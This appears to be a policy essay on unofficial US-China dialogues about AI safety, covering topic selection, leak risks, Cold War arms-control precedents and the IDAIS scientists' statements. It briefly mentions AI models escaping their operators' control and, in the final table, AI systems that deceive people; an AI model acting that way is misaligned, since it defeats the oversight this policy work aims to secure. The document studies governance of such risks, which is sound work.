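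For many subjects an organiser needs both scientists and former officials. Suppose the aim is for each country to warn the other when a model escapes its operators' control. Scientists have to define "escape" precisely enough that two engineers would agree on whether one had happened. Former officials have to work out whom the engineer calls, and what that person may tell a foreign government without waiting a week for clearance. A mixed meeting can assign these tasks to separate working groups, or one dialogue can pass its results to another.

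### Counting the dialogues

*The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) counted eight track 1.5 and track two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two focused on the safety and governance of frontier AI. By comparison, the United States and China alone had at least 40 unofficial dialogues on all subjects. Participants in the AI dialogues were mainly former officials and other foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, company representatives or specialists in fields such as biosecurity.

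In September 2026 Kimmel cited a newer Concordia count of 12 dialogues, which may not count the same thing as the earlier figure of eight. The eight covered AI in general and included track 1.5 talks. Kimmel calls the 12 "Track IIs" and describes them as talks that have brought out critical AI safety risks, but does not give Concordia's rule for including them. If the 12 are all about safety, they should be compared with the two of 2024, and the number has grown sixfold. If they cover AI in general, the number has grown by half, from eight. If Concordia now leaves out track 1.5 talks, neither comparison works.

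Even consistent counts over time would measure only activity. Concordia counted the International Dialogues on AI Safety as one dialogue after two meetings, so a dialogue that meets for ten years could still add only one to the total.

### Looking for common ground in documents

To choose a subject, an organiser can start with what each country already says to its own people. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, executive orders, company white papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. The researchers read them line by line in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or method of governance discussed. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what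 each country tells its domestic audience.

They then graded the overlap on each subject. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence indicated different understandings. Two authors graded each case independently and resolved any disagreements through discussion. They did not formally measure how often they had initially agreed, so the grades depend a good deal on their judgement.

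The two countries' views on risks overlapped strongly for unreliable systems and for systems whose workings users cannot see. The overlap was moderate for dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias and several other risks, and weak only for privacy. The countries agreed less on what to do. Both strongly favoured bringing companies, academics and officials together, and using AI itself to improve safety. They agreed moderately on testing, outside audits, and licensing or registration, but only weakly on legal liability and on controls over chips and data.

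A moderate grade can hide an important difference. The United States and China both want developers to test models before release, but they look for different things. President Biden's 2023 executive order addressed how much a model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, beyond what that person could find on the internet. A safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank included hazardous chemicals, but under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography, so it was closer to a test of whether the model says something forbidden than of whether it makes a weapon easier to build.

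Siddiqui and colleagues assign subjects to different forums. Governments would discuss tests for capabilities that threaten national security, and ways to keep those capabilities from non-state actors such as terrorists. Standards bodies would handle reliability and other ordinary product safety issues. Companies would work on labels for AI-generated content. Track two dialogues would explore newer ideas, such as rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

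The American half of the study is out of date because it relied heavily on Biden's order, which President Trump rescinded before the paper came out. In the Chinese half, nearly half of the passages came from companies, which do not speak for the Chinese government. The study also notes that common ground on a subject does not make it the most valuable one to discuss. Countries that already agree that software should be reliable may have little need of a dialogue about it. Subjects with moderate overlap may be more promising, since both sides have a reason to attend and something left to work out.

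### Subjects that might leak

A subject can be unsafe to discuss with a rival even when both sides agree that it matters. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) distinguish two kinds of leak. One is proliferation, the spread of knowledge about how to build systems that could do harm. The other is unintended disclosure of how capable a country's systems already are. Even describing what a company is investing in may reveal its progress. A rival could use that information to find a weakness, or might act more boldly once it knows the country's capabilities.

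Some safety techniques can cause proliferation because they also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which makes the model easier for anyone to steer, including hackers. Guest and Williams therefore prefer techniques that add little to a model's abilities, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally. They also consider it fairly safe to compare regulations, share lessons from outside audits and discuss "red lines" that no developer should cross.

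*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) rates each area of joint research on four risks: that the work would advance the most capable AI anywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

| Area | Advances frontier AI | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
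|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about a system or its hardware | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: writing down agreed procedures | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: shared computers or software tools | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations: methods for testing models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

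Protocols, such as an agreed definition of an "AI incident", are the most suitable subject because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Verification is also suitable because the parties can decide in advance which claims to check. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. But an inspector who comes to count chips in a data centre may also see how the building is guarded, and a government that helps to write the checking software could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws in it.

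Evaluations are a harder subject because a good tester tries to get the best performance from a model. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A rival could use a test method that includes a new technique like this to improve its own model. Testing whether a model can help with weapons also draws on specialist knowledge that governments guard for other reasons.

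Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. An AI safety technique would also have to be explainable without revealing anything sensitive about the model, which will not be possible for some techniques.

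The ratings are the authors' judgements about broad areas and cover only the risks, not how much good a project would do. A protocol may be the safest thing to work on because it requires almost nothing of anyone.

### What former negotiators think can work

Officials may still make no progress on a subject that both countries care about and can safely discuss. Kimmel tried to measure this by asking seven former US officials and six people in track two or AI safety to rate twelve topics. Some topics came from Siddiqui and colleagues and others from press coverage of the planned official dialogue. Each person scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility meant the chance that talks between the governments would lead to meaningful progress, given all the ways such talks fail. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

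The track two and safety group considered the topics more urgent and generally more feasible than the former officials did. The former officials listed only nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software as feasible.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics ranked highest: AI's help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Only nuclear risk is also on the former officials' short list. Those officials, who had negotiated with China, gave none of the other three a better than even chance, so these must have ranked highly because of their value or the second group's optimism. Kimmel still recommends beginning with these three, because the two sides can discuss them technically and the governments' interests generally align on them.

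With seven people in a group, one respondent changing a score from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3, which could easily reorder neighbouring topics. Kimmel recruited through personal contacts and their referrals, which narrows the sample further. The former officials were all American, so the poll includes no one who negotiated for Beijing. An organiser can infer that former American negotiators may well be harder to convince than safety researchers, but the exact order of the topics deserves little weight.

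### One subject, three tests

A proposed dialogue on stopping terrorists and other non-state actors from using AI to make biological weapons should pass three tests. Both countries must share an interest in the subject, the experts must be able to discuss it safely, and some official must be able to use the result.

Both governments want to prevent a terrorist group from releasing a pathogen. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though the Chinese documents mentioned them less often. A Chinese standards committee included AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 text but removed them from a later draft. Interest among Chinese researchers was growing at the time. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had built a benchmark with questions on biological and chemical harm. In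 September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks where AI and biology overlap.

The countries may still disagree about the remedy. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so a terrorist could use one even if the developer regretted releasing it. Kimmel notes that American critics already complain about the spread of Chinese open-weight models. If the dialogue starts with a proposal to ban the release of such models, Chinese participants may see it as another attempt to hold their companies back. A better starting point would be what developers should test before release, which applies to models from either country.

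The safety of a dialogue depends on how the organiser divides the subject. Participants can discuss whether a test should compare a model's help with what a person could find online, who should run it, and whom a developer should tell about a bad result. They should leave out the test questions, the model's answers and any technique that made it more helpful. Guest and Williams list possible routes to catastrophic misuse among their lower-risk subjects, but in biology a detailed route would be a set of instructions. Each country can instead write its own questions, test its own models and report whether a model crossed an agreed threshold. Other countries would then have to trust the report, unless experts can develop a way to verify a test without seeing its contents.

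Officials in the United States and China could use the result. Under Trump's order of June 2026, American security agencies have a leading role in early access to frontier models, and they could add a biological test to any tests they already run. In China, providers of some AI services must file security assessments with the Cyberspace Administration, which could ask for the same kind of test. Both would need a short specification of what kind of help counts as dangerous, what comparison to make and what should happen when a model fails. A ten-page declaration on the dangers of biotechnology would be of little use to them.

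The dialogue needs a biosecurity specialist from each country, people who test models, and someone who knows how each agency works. Biosecurity specialists were among the people Concordia found scarce in 2024, so a convener who invites the usual participants will probably miss the most important ones.

Other subjects raise different problems. Both countries would like to protect their power grids from AI-assisted attacks by criminals, but a joint study of the risk might require each side to reveal how its own systems work, as Bucknall and colleagues observe of digital infrastructure in general. Labels for AI-generated content are safe to discuss and interest both countries, but the people who could use the results work largely in companies and industry associations, so retired generals would be the wrong group to start with.

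### Unrepresentative, state-approved and leaky?

Critics can fairly say that the participants represent nobody. Organisers choose people who want to talk, and such people tend to think dialogue is worthwhile. Even the expert consensus that a dialogue might start from can be lopsided. In one survey that Guest and colleagues draw on, 98 per cent of the 51 respondents supported five safety practices for developers, including outside audits, but the survey seems to have reached only Western experts.

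This matters when a group claims to speak for "experts in both countries", but hardly matters when it is designing a test, because the test works or fails regardless of who thought of it. The remedy is to say who took part, as far as confidentiality allows, and to invite people who doubt the whole enterprise. A proposal that has withstood a China hawk's objections is also more likely to withstand those of an official with similar views.

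Critics are often right that Chinese participants have state approval. In 2023 Guest and colleagues pointed to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, then a leading developer of frontier models, which is funded by the central and city governments. Excluding everyone from such institutions would remove many of the people who know Chinese models best, along with their access to officials. But an American participant should not count agreement from three state-backed institutes as three independent opinions. It may be one opinion, useful mainly because it shows what the government lets people say.

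Guest and colleagues argue that a dialogue adds little risk of leaks, because a researcher who wants to share a method can already publish it or present it at a conference. Someone who thinks sharing is wrong will presumably keep quiet in a dialogue too, especially in front of a rival. Bucknall and colleagues add that American and Chinese researchers already collaborate more than those of any other two countries. The argument works well for academics, who publish most of what they do. It is weaker for employees of companies that keep their methods secret, who could reveal unpublished work through a careless answer over dinner. It also barely addresses the risk that participants will disclose how capable their country's systems are, which may be secret even when the underlying science is public.

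Organisers can ban discussion of technical details about building more capable models, choose people who will respect the ban, and keep to general questions where possible. They can also leave out researchers who work on the most advanced models, though the group then loses the people who know how those models behave. Guest and Williams deliberately leave aside the risk that attending a dialogue makes a participant an easier target for espionage. None of these rules protects against that risk, so a researcher whose laptop holds trade secrets should leave it at home.

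## How unofficial ideas become government policy

Transfer is the movement of ideas, people or working habits from an unofficial dialogue into official policy or negotiation. Without it, a dialogue can follow all the advice on funding, guests and confidentiality and still leave government policy unchanged. Most research on transfer concerns civil or ethnic conflicts and the Cold War. The Cold War cases are the closest to AI because they also involved scientists from rival powers discussing a dangerous technology.

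### From the meeting to the ministry

Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, ran private problem-solving workshops for Israelis and Palestinians from the 1970s. A few politically influential people from each side explained what they feared and needed, then looked together for solutions both sides could accept. Kelman wanted to change the participants' minds and to get their new ideas into political debate at home. These aims are in tension because the best-connected participants are often the least free to consider new ideas.

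The psychologist Ronald Fisher made transfer a subject of study in its own right, tracing how changed attitudes and draft proposals move from workshops into official talks. Esra Çuhadar, a political scientist who compared Israeli-Palestinian unofficial work on water and on Jerusalem, is also interested in transfer to the public. Negotiators can hardly sign something that voters have never heard of. Transfer also depends on the purpose of the talks. When they run alongside official negotiations, as some of those in Peter Jones's book do, a negotiator is already waiting for ideas. When people set up talks because their governments are not speaking, they also have to find someone who wants the results.

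In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas and his colleagues argued that governments facing technical questions they do not understand turn to networks of experts, which they called epistemic communities. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) gives the group's definition, under which members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to see. A group of American and Chinese AI researchers would not necessarily meet this definition, since they may agree on how to test a model but disagree about whether any government should require the test. Adler describes the spread of expert ideas as a kind of evolution, in which governments select a few ideas and then retain and spread them.

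These accounts fit together as five steps:

1. Someone frames the idea so that a government can see what it would gain.
2. A person whom officials trust carries it to them.
3. An official with authority adopts it and argues for it inside the government.
4. A political opening, such as a new leader or a summit, makes a change of policy worth the trouble.
5. A ministry turns the idea into a draft clause, an order or a budget line.

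An idea can fail at any step, and the steps do not have to come in this order. A new leader may want a change before anyone has a workable proposal.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Unofficial ideas became government policy on nuclear testing. In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped underground tests and hoped the United States would do the same. The Reagan administration refused. Its main public objection to a test ban was that nobody could verify one, because seismometers outside the Soviet Union might not distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake.

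Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who took part in what followed, describes it in *Arms Control Physics* (1989). Three plans for monitoring stations were circulating. An international group of legislators wanted to monitor a joint American-Soviet halt to testing. Jack Evernden of the US Geological Survey wanted data for a treaty that would ban all but the smallest tests. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, wanted a wholly private project. Cochran wrote to both leaders in early 1986, learned that the Soviet foreign ministry would not accept his plan, and was ready to give up. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists suggested that he try the Soviet Academy of Sciences instead.

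At a meeting in Virginia that March, the Academy's delegation liked the idea. In April von Hippel went with the legislators to see the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. They had tea and exchanged polite statements, and von Hippel could not tell whether they had achieved anything. He therefore suggested seeing Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who was a vice president of the Academy and knew Gorbachev personally. Velikhov began by asking, "Do you have any good ideas?" By the end of the meeting they had agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the following month.

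The legislators' plan would have required Reagan to stop testing, and Evernden's plan needed the American government's support. The workshop participants therefore agreed on a private project. It would use Evernden's design for the monitoring system and a scientific director whom the legislators had recruited, and the NRDC would raise the American share of the money. Less than two months later, American seismologists were recording data 100 kilometres from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

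The foreign ministry and the Academy had considered much the same proposal. The ministry probably saw it as a concession on verification, whereas the Academy could treat it as research. Velikhov was close enough to Gorbachev to bring him the proposal and sponsor it, which must have saved a lot of time.

Von Hippel thinks the project probably had more political impact than Gorbachev's halt to testing. The project showed that Moscow would accept monitoring on its own soil, and it did so before the two governments concluded their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Von Hippel helped arrange the project, so he is not a neutral judge. But the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who has studied these networks for decades, also counts Soviet acceptance of intrusive inspections among their successes or partial successes (*Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, 2023).

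Washington did not adopt the idea. An assistant to Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, explained that verification had been a "showstopper" for the test ban and that the NRDC was out to undermine that argument. The project made it harder for officials to use verification as an excuse, but the United States went on testing. Von Hippel observes that governments dislike sponsoring research on decisions they have not yet made, because the results may weaken objections they will want to raise later. Private scientists can do the research anyway. Some officials welcome this and see them as scouts who map the ground before the government's own experts move in.

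### Missile defence, 1964 to 1972

The most famous case of an unofficial idea becoming arms control policy is much harder to trace than the seismic project. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected an American proposal to limit defences against ballistic missiles. He thought that defences saved lives and that offensive weapons should be limited instead. But in May 1972 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country to defend only its capital and one launch site for long-range missiles.

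American scientists had two arguments against missile defence. The first was that it would intensify the arms race, because if one country could shoot down 500 missiles, the other's cheapest response would be to build 500 more. The second was that if both countries had defences, each would have a reason to strike first in a crisis, because a defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the weaker retaliation of a country that had already been hit.

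The Americans put these arguments to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957, when scientists from the two countries had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy. They also used a smaller Soviet-American study group, an idea that came up at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side until 1975. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that the scientists needed this smaller forum to have any political effect. A third series, the Dartmouth Conferences, started around 1960 and included writers, businesspeople and politicians as well as academics. These meetings needed little money. According to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, the American Pugwash group estimated that it needed $50,000 for 1963, and in most years it made do with about half that.

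Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, who relies mainly on Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*, sets out the case for Pugwash as a chain of four claims:

1. American scientists came to believe that missile defences were destabilising.
2. They convinced influential Soviet scientists, at Pugwash and at related meetings.
3. The Soviet scientists passed these concerns on to their leaders.
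4. The leaders agreed to limits because of them.

The Americans reached their view on their own. Adler cites a paper on missile defence and the arms race that Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann gave at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. Pugwash spread an existing idea, which is less than advocates of dialogue usually promise.

There is also good evidence that the Americans changed some Soviet minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, though accounts of his views vary. Two Americans who met him before and after the change attributed it to the informal meetings in between. Von Hippel names two senior Soviet scientists who later helped persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Academy.

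The Soviet participants in Pugwash could perhaps have picked up the argument against missile defence from American journals, but American writers discussed the subject in terms of American interests. In person, an American could explain why limits would suit Moscow, and return to the subject at the next meeting if his Soviet colleague was not convinced. Some Soviet citizens turned against missile defence without attending Pugwash, but Evangelista thinks they were unusually independent, so they may not be typical.

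It is harder to show that the scientists persuaded Soviet leaders. They had links to Brezhnev, to Kosygin and to members of the commission on arms control. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, and the leaders learned of the disagreement. Soviet officials sat in on the study group that December, and one Soviet participant in Pugwash was a KGB agent who could have reported directly to the leadership. But there is very little evidence that any scientist made the case to a leader in person, though Soviet secrecy may be the reason.

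In September 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a report for the Academy on fifteen years of Pugwash. He listed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty among the agreements that had grown out of its proposals, and explained that participants could "unofficially inform those government bodies" that dealt with the problems. He had used this channel himself. But he was also asking the government to keep supporting Pugwash, which gave him a reason to overstate its influence, and his list also included the Biological Weapons Convention, the Seabed Treaty and three other agreements.

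The last claim is the weakest. Several other things could have influenced Soviet leaders, and most of them changed between 1967 and 1972. The Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1967 but caught up in numbers by about 1970. Soviet leaders had little reason to accept limits while they were behind, but may have wanted to make the balance official once they had drawn level. Cost mattered too. Nikita Khrushchev, Brezhnev's predecessor, had complained in 1960 that missiles "are not cucumbers", since nobody can eat them. Adler adds that Soviet leaders wanted better relations with the West and saw the Americans as well ahead in technology.

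Parity can explain the timing better than the scientists' argument can. That argument had reached Soviet colleagues three years before Kosygin rejected limits, so it cannot by itself explain why his government later accepted them. But parity and cost do not explain why the Soviet Union gave up defences rather than saving money by building fewer offensive missiles. The American lead in technology might explain that. A ban on defences benefits a country whose rival would build better ones, and Soviet generals could have worked this out without the scientists.

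Soviet leaders may also have stopped believing that the defences would work, though Rani considers it about equally likely that they still had some hope for the technology. If they had given up on it, they could get a diplomatic success by forgoing something of little use, and the scientists made no difference. If they still had hope, they needed a reason to forgo a weapon they wanted, and the scientists' argument was probably crucial. The Soviet government used that argument in public and in private messages to Washington, but it may have been choosing terms that the Americans would like. American officials were making the same argument, so Soviet leaders would have heard it even without the scientists.

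One reader asked Rani how a coin toss of this kind could make Pugwash a "big win". She told another that Pugwash was probably necessary for the Soviet side to propose extensive limits, but not for the treaty, since Moscow might have accepted an American proposal during bargaining. That seems about right, though even the claim about the Soviet proposal depends on her view that Soviet leaders had no other sufficient reason to make it. Kubbig goes further and credits Pugwash and the study group with a radical change in the Soviet position. The sources for such claims overlap more than their number suggests. Rani relies on Evangelista, Adler cites von Hippel on the early meetings, and von Hippel cites a footnote.

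Arms control ideas entered the US government partly through people who already knew them and then took government jobs. Around 1960 Doty attended an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT with McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger. Both men were therefore familiar with the subject when they became national security adviser, Bundy to President Kennedy in 1961 and Kissinger to President Nixon in 1969.

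### A civil war in Tajikistan

The Dartmouth Conferences contributed a method as well as ideas. In 1992 their task force on regional conflicts decided to apply what it had learned from years of American-Soviet discussion to the civil war in Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. Harold Saunders, a retired American diplomat, led the effort. The Inter-Tajik Dialogue began in 1993 and brought together members of the warring factions in meetings chaired in turn by Americans and Russians. The participants issued their first joint memorandum in March 1994, and official negotiations under the United Nations opened the next month.

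One month is almost too short a gap for the memorandum to have prompted the negotiations, because governments and armed groups rarely decide to negotiate, choose delegates and agree on a venue within a few weeks. The dialogue more likely helped during the preceding year, when members of the factions found out whether they had anything to discuss. The United Nations, Russia and Iran were also pressing the two sides to talk.

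The dialogue continued alongside the negotiations. In a memorandum of May 1996, its participants wrote that the main obstacle to peace was the lack of an adequate understanding on how to share power among regions, parties and nationalities. The peace agreement of June 1997 gave the opposition a share of government posts, which matches the memorandum. But many civil wars end with some division of posts, so the negotiators could have arrived at it without the dialogue. Observers agree that the dialogue mattered but cannot say how much.

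### Ideas that went nowhere

In March 1983 Reagan announced a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, which critics called Star Wars. Velikhov and other Soviet scientists set up a committee, partly to repeat the exchanges of the 1960s with the roles reversed, hoping to persuade the American government, through American scientists, that missile defence was a mistake. They talked to Americans of every opinion, including Edward Teller, a leading supporter of the programme. In 1986 they published a book in Russian and English, arguing that the Soviet Union could defeat space-based defences with much cheaper countermeasures. Some Soviet citizens wrote in to demand their prosecution for giving away secrets.

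Von Hippel calls the Soviet experts' direct effect on the American debate over the Strategic Defense Initiative "negligible". They had plenty of access to Americans, but Reagan himself was committed to the programme, so it is hard to see who in his administration could have sponsored their case. They had more success at home. Von Hippel credits them with helping to persuade Gorbachev to rely on countermeasures rather than build a Soviet version.

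A joint proposal to ban nuclear reactors in orbit also failed, this time in Moscow. Roald Sagdeev, who headed the Soviet space research institute, signed it with American scientists in May 1988. Soviet reactor specialists responded with an article from the state news agency on the importance of space reactors, then sent a delegation to New Mexico to offer some for sale. The delegation's leader said he and Sagdeev had exchanged views before the trip and were both glad they could finally do so in their own country.

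Evangelista's explanation of the Soviet successes also helps explain this failure. In a centralised state, outsiders have few ways in, and the leadership decides who may use them. The Communist Party's Central Committee considered even a scientist's trip to a Pugwash meeting. But once the leaders were persuaded, they could act without winning over a legislature. In August 1983, after talks with American scientists, the Soviet Union stopped testing antisatellite weapons. In late 1988 Gorbachev decided to remove 10,000 tanks from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. West European analysts had explained to his advisers the year before why armies should give up offensive weapons first, and von Hippel thinks these analysts probably influenced Gorbachev.

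Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, finds that after 1989 reform allowed advocates of disarmament to speak more freely, but they became less effective at getting their policies carried out. The dispute over reactors, in which both Sagdeev and the people who built reactors could speak freely, looks like an early example.

American scientists had the opposite difficulty for much of the Cold War. They could testify to Congress, write to newspapers and brief officials, but so could weapons laboratories and anyone else with an opinion. Physics Today's review of *Unarmed Forces* adds that institutions in both countries tended to dismiss scientists as "amateurs".

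### Conditions for transfer

Rani attributes the influence of Pugwash to well-connected participants, frequent contact between people who trusted each other, and a government that was already interested. Kubbig emphasises good timing, lasting networks and a search for common interests. The seismic project and the failures add a few more conditions:

- The government can see the idea as serving an interest it already has. Gorbachev wanted a test ban before anyone offered him seismometers.
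- The carrier has access to decision-makers and the trust of the other side. Velikhov had both.
- The same people meet often enough to deal with objections. A single conference in 1964 would probably not have changed the Soviet delegation's view of missile defence.
- Someone with authority is free to adopt the idea. The Soviet critics of Star Wars had no such person in Washington.
- A worked-out proposal exists when the opening comes. The NRDC could commit itself on the spot in May 1986.
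- Nobody with comparable influence at home stands to lose much. The reactor builders had an industry to protect.
- One government can take a first step without waiting for the other. The seismologists began work in Kazakhstan while Washington was still opposed.

The list comes from a few cases, most of them studied because they seem to have worked. Dialogues that met all seven conditions and achieved nothing would be very informative, but few books cover them. An organiser can use the list to spot a likely obstacle, but not to predict success by counting how many conditions a dialogue meets.

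### Four tests of influence

Organisers and donors have an obvious interest in claiming influence, and governments may prefer to deny it. Four tests can help an outsider decide.

First, the idea must reach the government before the policy changes, early enough for officials to act on it but not so early that other causes probably explain the change. The plausible delay depends on the policy. Two months was enough for a few seismometers, but a month is suspiciously quick for a peace process and eight years is slow for a treaty.

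The next test is whether anyone can name the person who carried the idea into government and show whom that person told. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the privacy of the meetings among the difficulties of research on Pugwash. Confidentiality therefore hides evidence that the dialogue worked, as well as reducing accountability. Organisers could reduce the problem by depositing minutes in an archive for release after twenty years. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) note that influence can also be indirect. An indirect route, such as through a student who later joins a ministry, is even harder to document.

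The content should also match, preferably in a detail officials were unlikely to think of themselves. A particular design for a monitoring network is much better evidence of influence than a general call for fewer weapons, which proves nothing. Even a close match may leave the source uncertain. In Moscow in April 1985, Stone told his hosts that American support for Star Wars would disappear if both countries reduced their offensive weapons. In February 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued publicly that Moscow should stop making arms reductions conditional on limits to Star Wars, which he expected to collapse by itself. A later change in Soviet policy could match both men's advice.

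Finally, to credit dialogue with a policy change, researchers have to show that rival explanations are weak. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), writing about the end of the Cold War, complain that scholars have built dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Soviet choices but only a few simple accounts of the economic pressures. Studies of dialogue can easily develop the same imbalance, because researchers interview the participants, who remember their conversations better than the budget pressures of the time.

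| Change in policy | Timing | Carrier | Matching content | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet acceptance of limits on missile defence, 1972 | Eight years after the Udaipur paper, with a refusal in between | Named, but no record of what the leaders heard | Close, though American officials argued the same | Strong: parity, cost, the American lead in technology, doubts that defences worked |
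| Soviet permission for seismic stations, 1986 | Within two months of the workshop | Velikhov, according to von Hippel | Very close | Weak on the details; Gorbachev's wish for a test ban explains only his willingness |
| Official negotiations in Tajikistan, 1994 | One month after the first memorandum | Members of the factions took part; their effect on the decision to negotiate is unclear | Loose | Strong: pressure from the United Nations, Russia and Iran |
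| Gorbachev's decision not to copy Star Wars | After the scientists had studied countermeasures | Velikhov and his committee | Close | Moderate: countermeasures were also cheaper |

Only the seismic project does well on all four tests, perhaps because it was the smallest change. One sponsor can be enough to get a government to let a few foreigners install instruments. A treaty on missile defence involves the armed forces, the budget and relations with a rival, and each of these provides another explanation for the outcome.

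### Where nuclear precedents fit AI badly

Governments owned the missiles, so when Brezhnev accepted limits on missile defence, he could order his ministries to comply. But private companies own most frontier AI models and employ many of the people who understand them best. A government that accepts an idea about AI may still have to persuade or force those companies to act on it, and they can lobby against it. The main argument may therefore begin at the fifth step, when a ministry gives the idea a concrete form.

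The companies also make it harder to choose who should carry the ideas. Artsimovich had a position to protect in the Soviet system, but he did not answer to shareholders. A researcher at an AI company may know more about the latest models than any professor but have to keep most of it confidential. Foreign officials may also wonder whether the researcher's warning is partly an attempt to gain an advantage over competitors, as Chinese commentators did when Amodei called for a slowdown. An academic is easier to believe on this point, but their knowledge of the models may be a year out of date.

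A company can adopt a safety test without waiting for its government. The scientists at Pugwash, by contrast, could not limit missile defences by changing how their laboratories worked. An idea from an AI dialogue could spread through companies and become common practice before it reaches a ministry, although a company can drop a voluntary test when it becomes inconvenient.

Missile defence may have been unusually easy to give up because it worked badly. Advanced AI is useful, and companies earn a lot of money from it. Missile defence is most comparable to AI uses that governments do not much want, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi rejected in 2024. Governments would be much harder to persuade to limit the training of more capable models, even if skilled intermediaries brought them the proposal.

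AI is also harder to count than missiles. The arms treaties of the 1970s limited missiles and launchers, which satellites could see. Von Hippel notes that nuclear warheads long went uncontrolled because they were too small for satellites to see. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy. Large data centres are visible from above, but a satellite cannot show what the computers inside are doing. AI also changes quickly, so if an argument about it took eight years to get from a conference to a treaty, as the argument about missile defence did, the models that first caused concern would be long obsolete.

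Evangelista questions how far the Soviet precedents apply to China, even on nuclear weapons. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and in relative decline from the 1970s, which gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to save money. He describes China's economy as strong and growing relative to America's. Soviet and American scientists seldom met, which made their conversations special. Chinese and American scientists today have much more contact, so any one meeting may matter less. Evangelista also asks whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected.

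## How scientists build support for AI safety inside a sceptical state

Velikhov got the seismic project approved because Gorbachev listened to him and because he had a workable plan from the Americans. A few Chinese scientists and former officials may be able to do something similar for AI. They bring home worked-out proposals from meetings with foreign colleagues, along with the signatures of famous scientists next to their own. They can also tell their government that other countries are writing rules and that China needs to be represented. But they still have to present safety as a way to achieve what officials already want, such as stability, economic growth or a larger role for China abroad.

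### Five meetings of scientists

Much of this contact has come through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists founded the series in 2023: Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to IDAIS. Each meeting has ended with a public statement.

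| Meeting | Main danger | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Compulsory registration of models above a set level of capability, including open-source copies; independent audits; immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Five specific red lines; registration of the largest models and training runs; access to world markets only for countries whose rules pass an international audit |
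| Venice, September 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Shared emergency plans; proof of safety before release; research on how states can check each other's claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people and escape control | Testing and monitoring by developers; red lines that an international body can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start |
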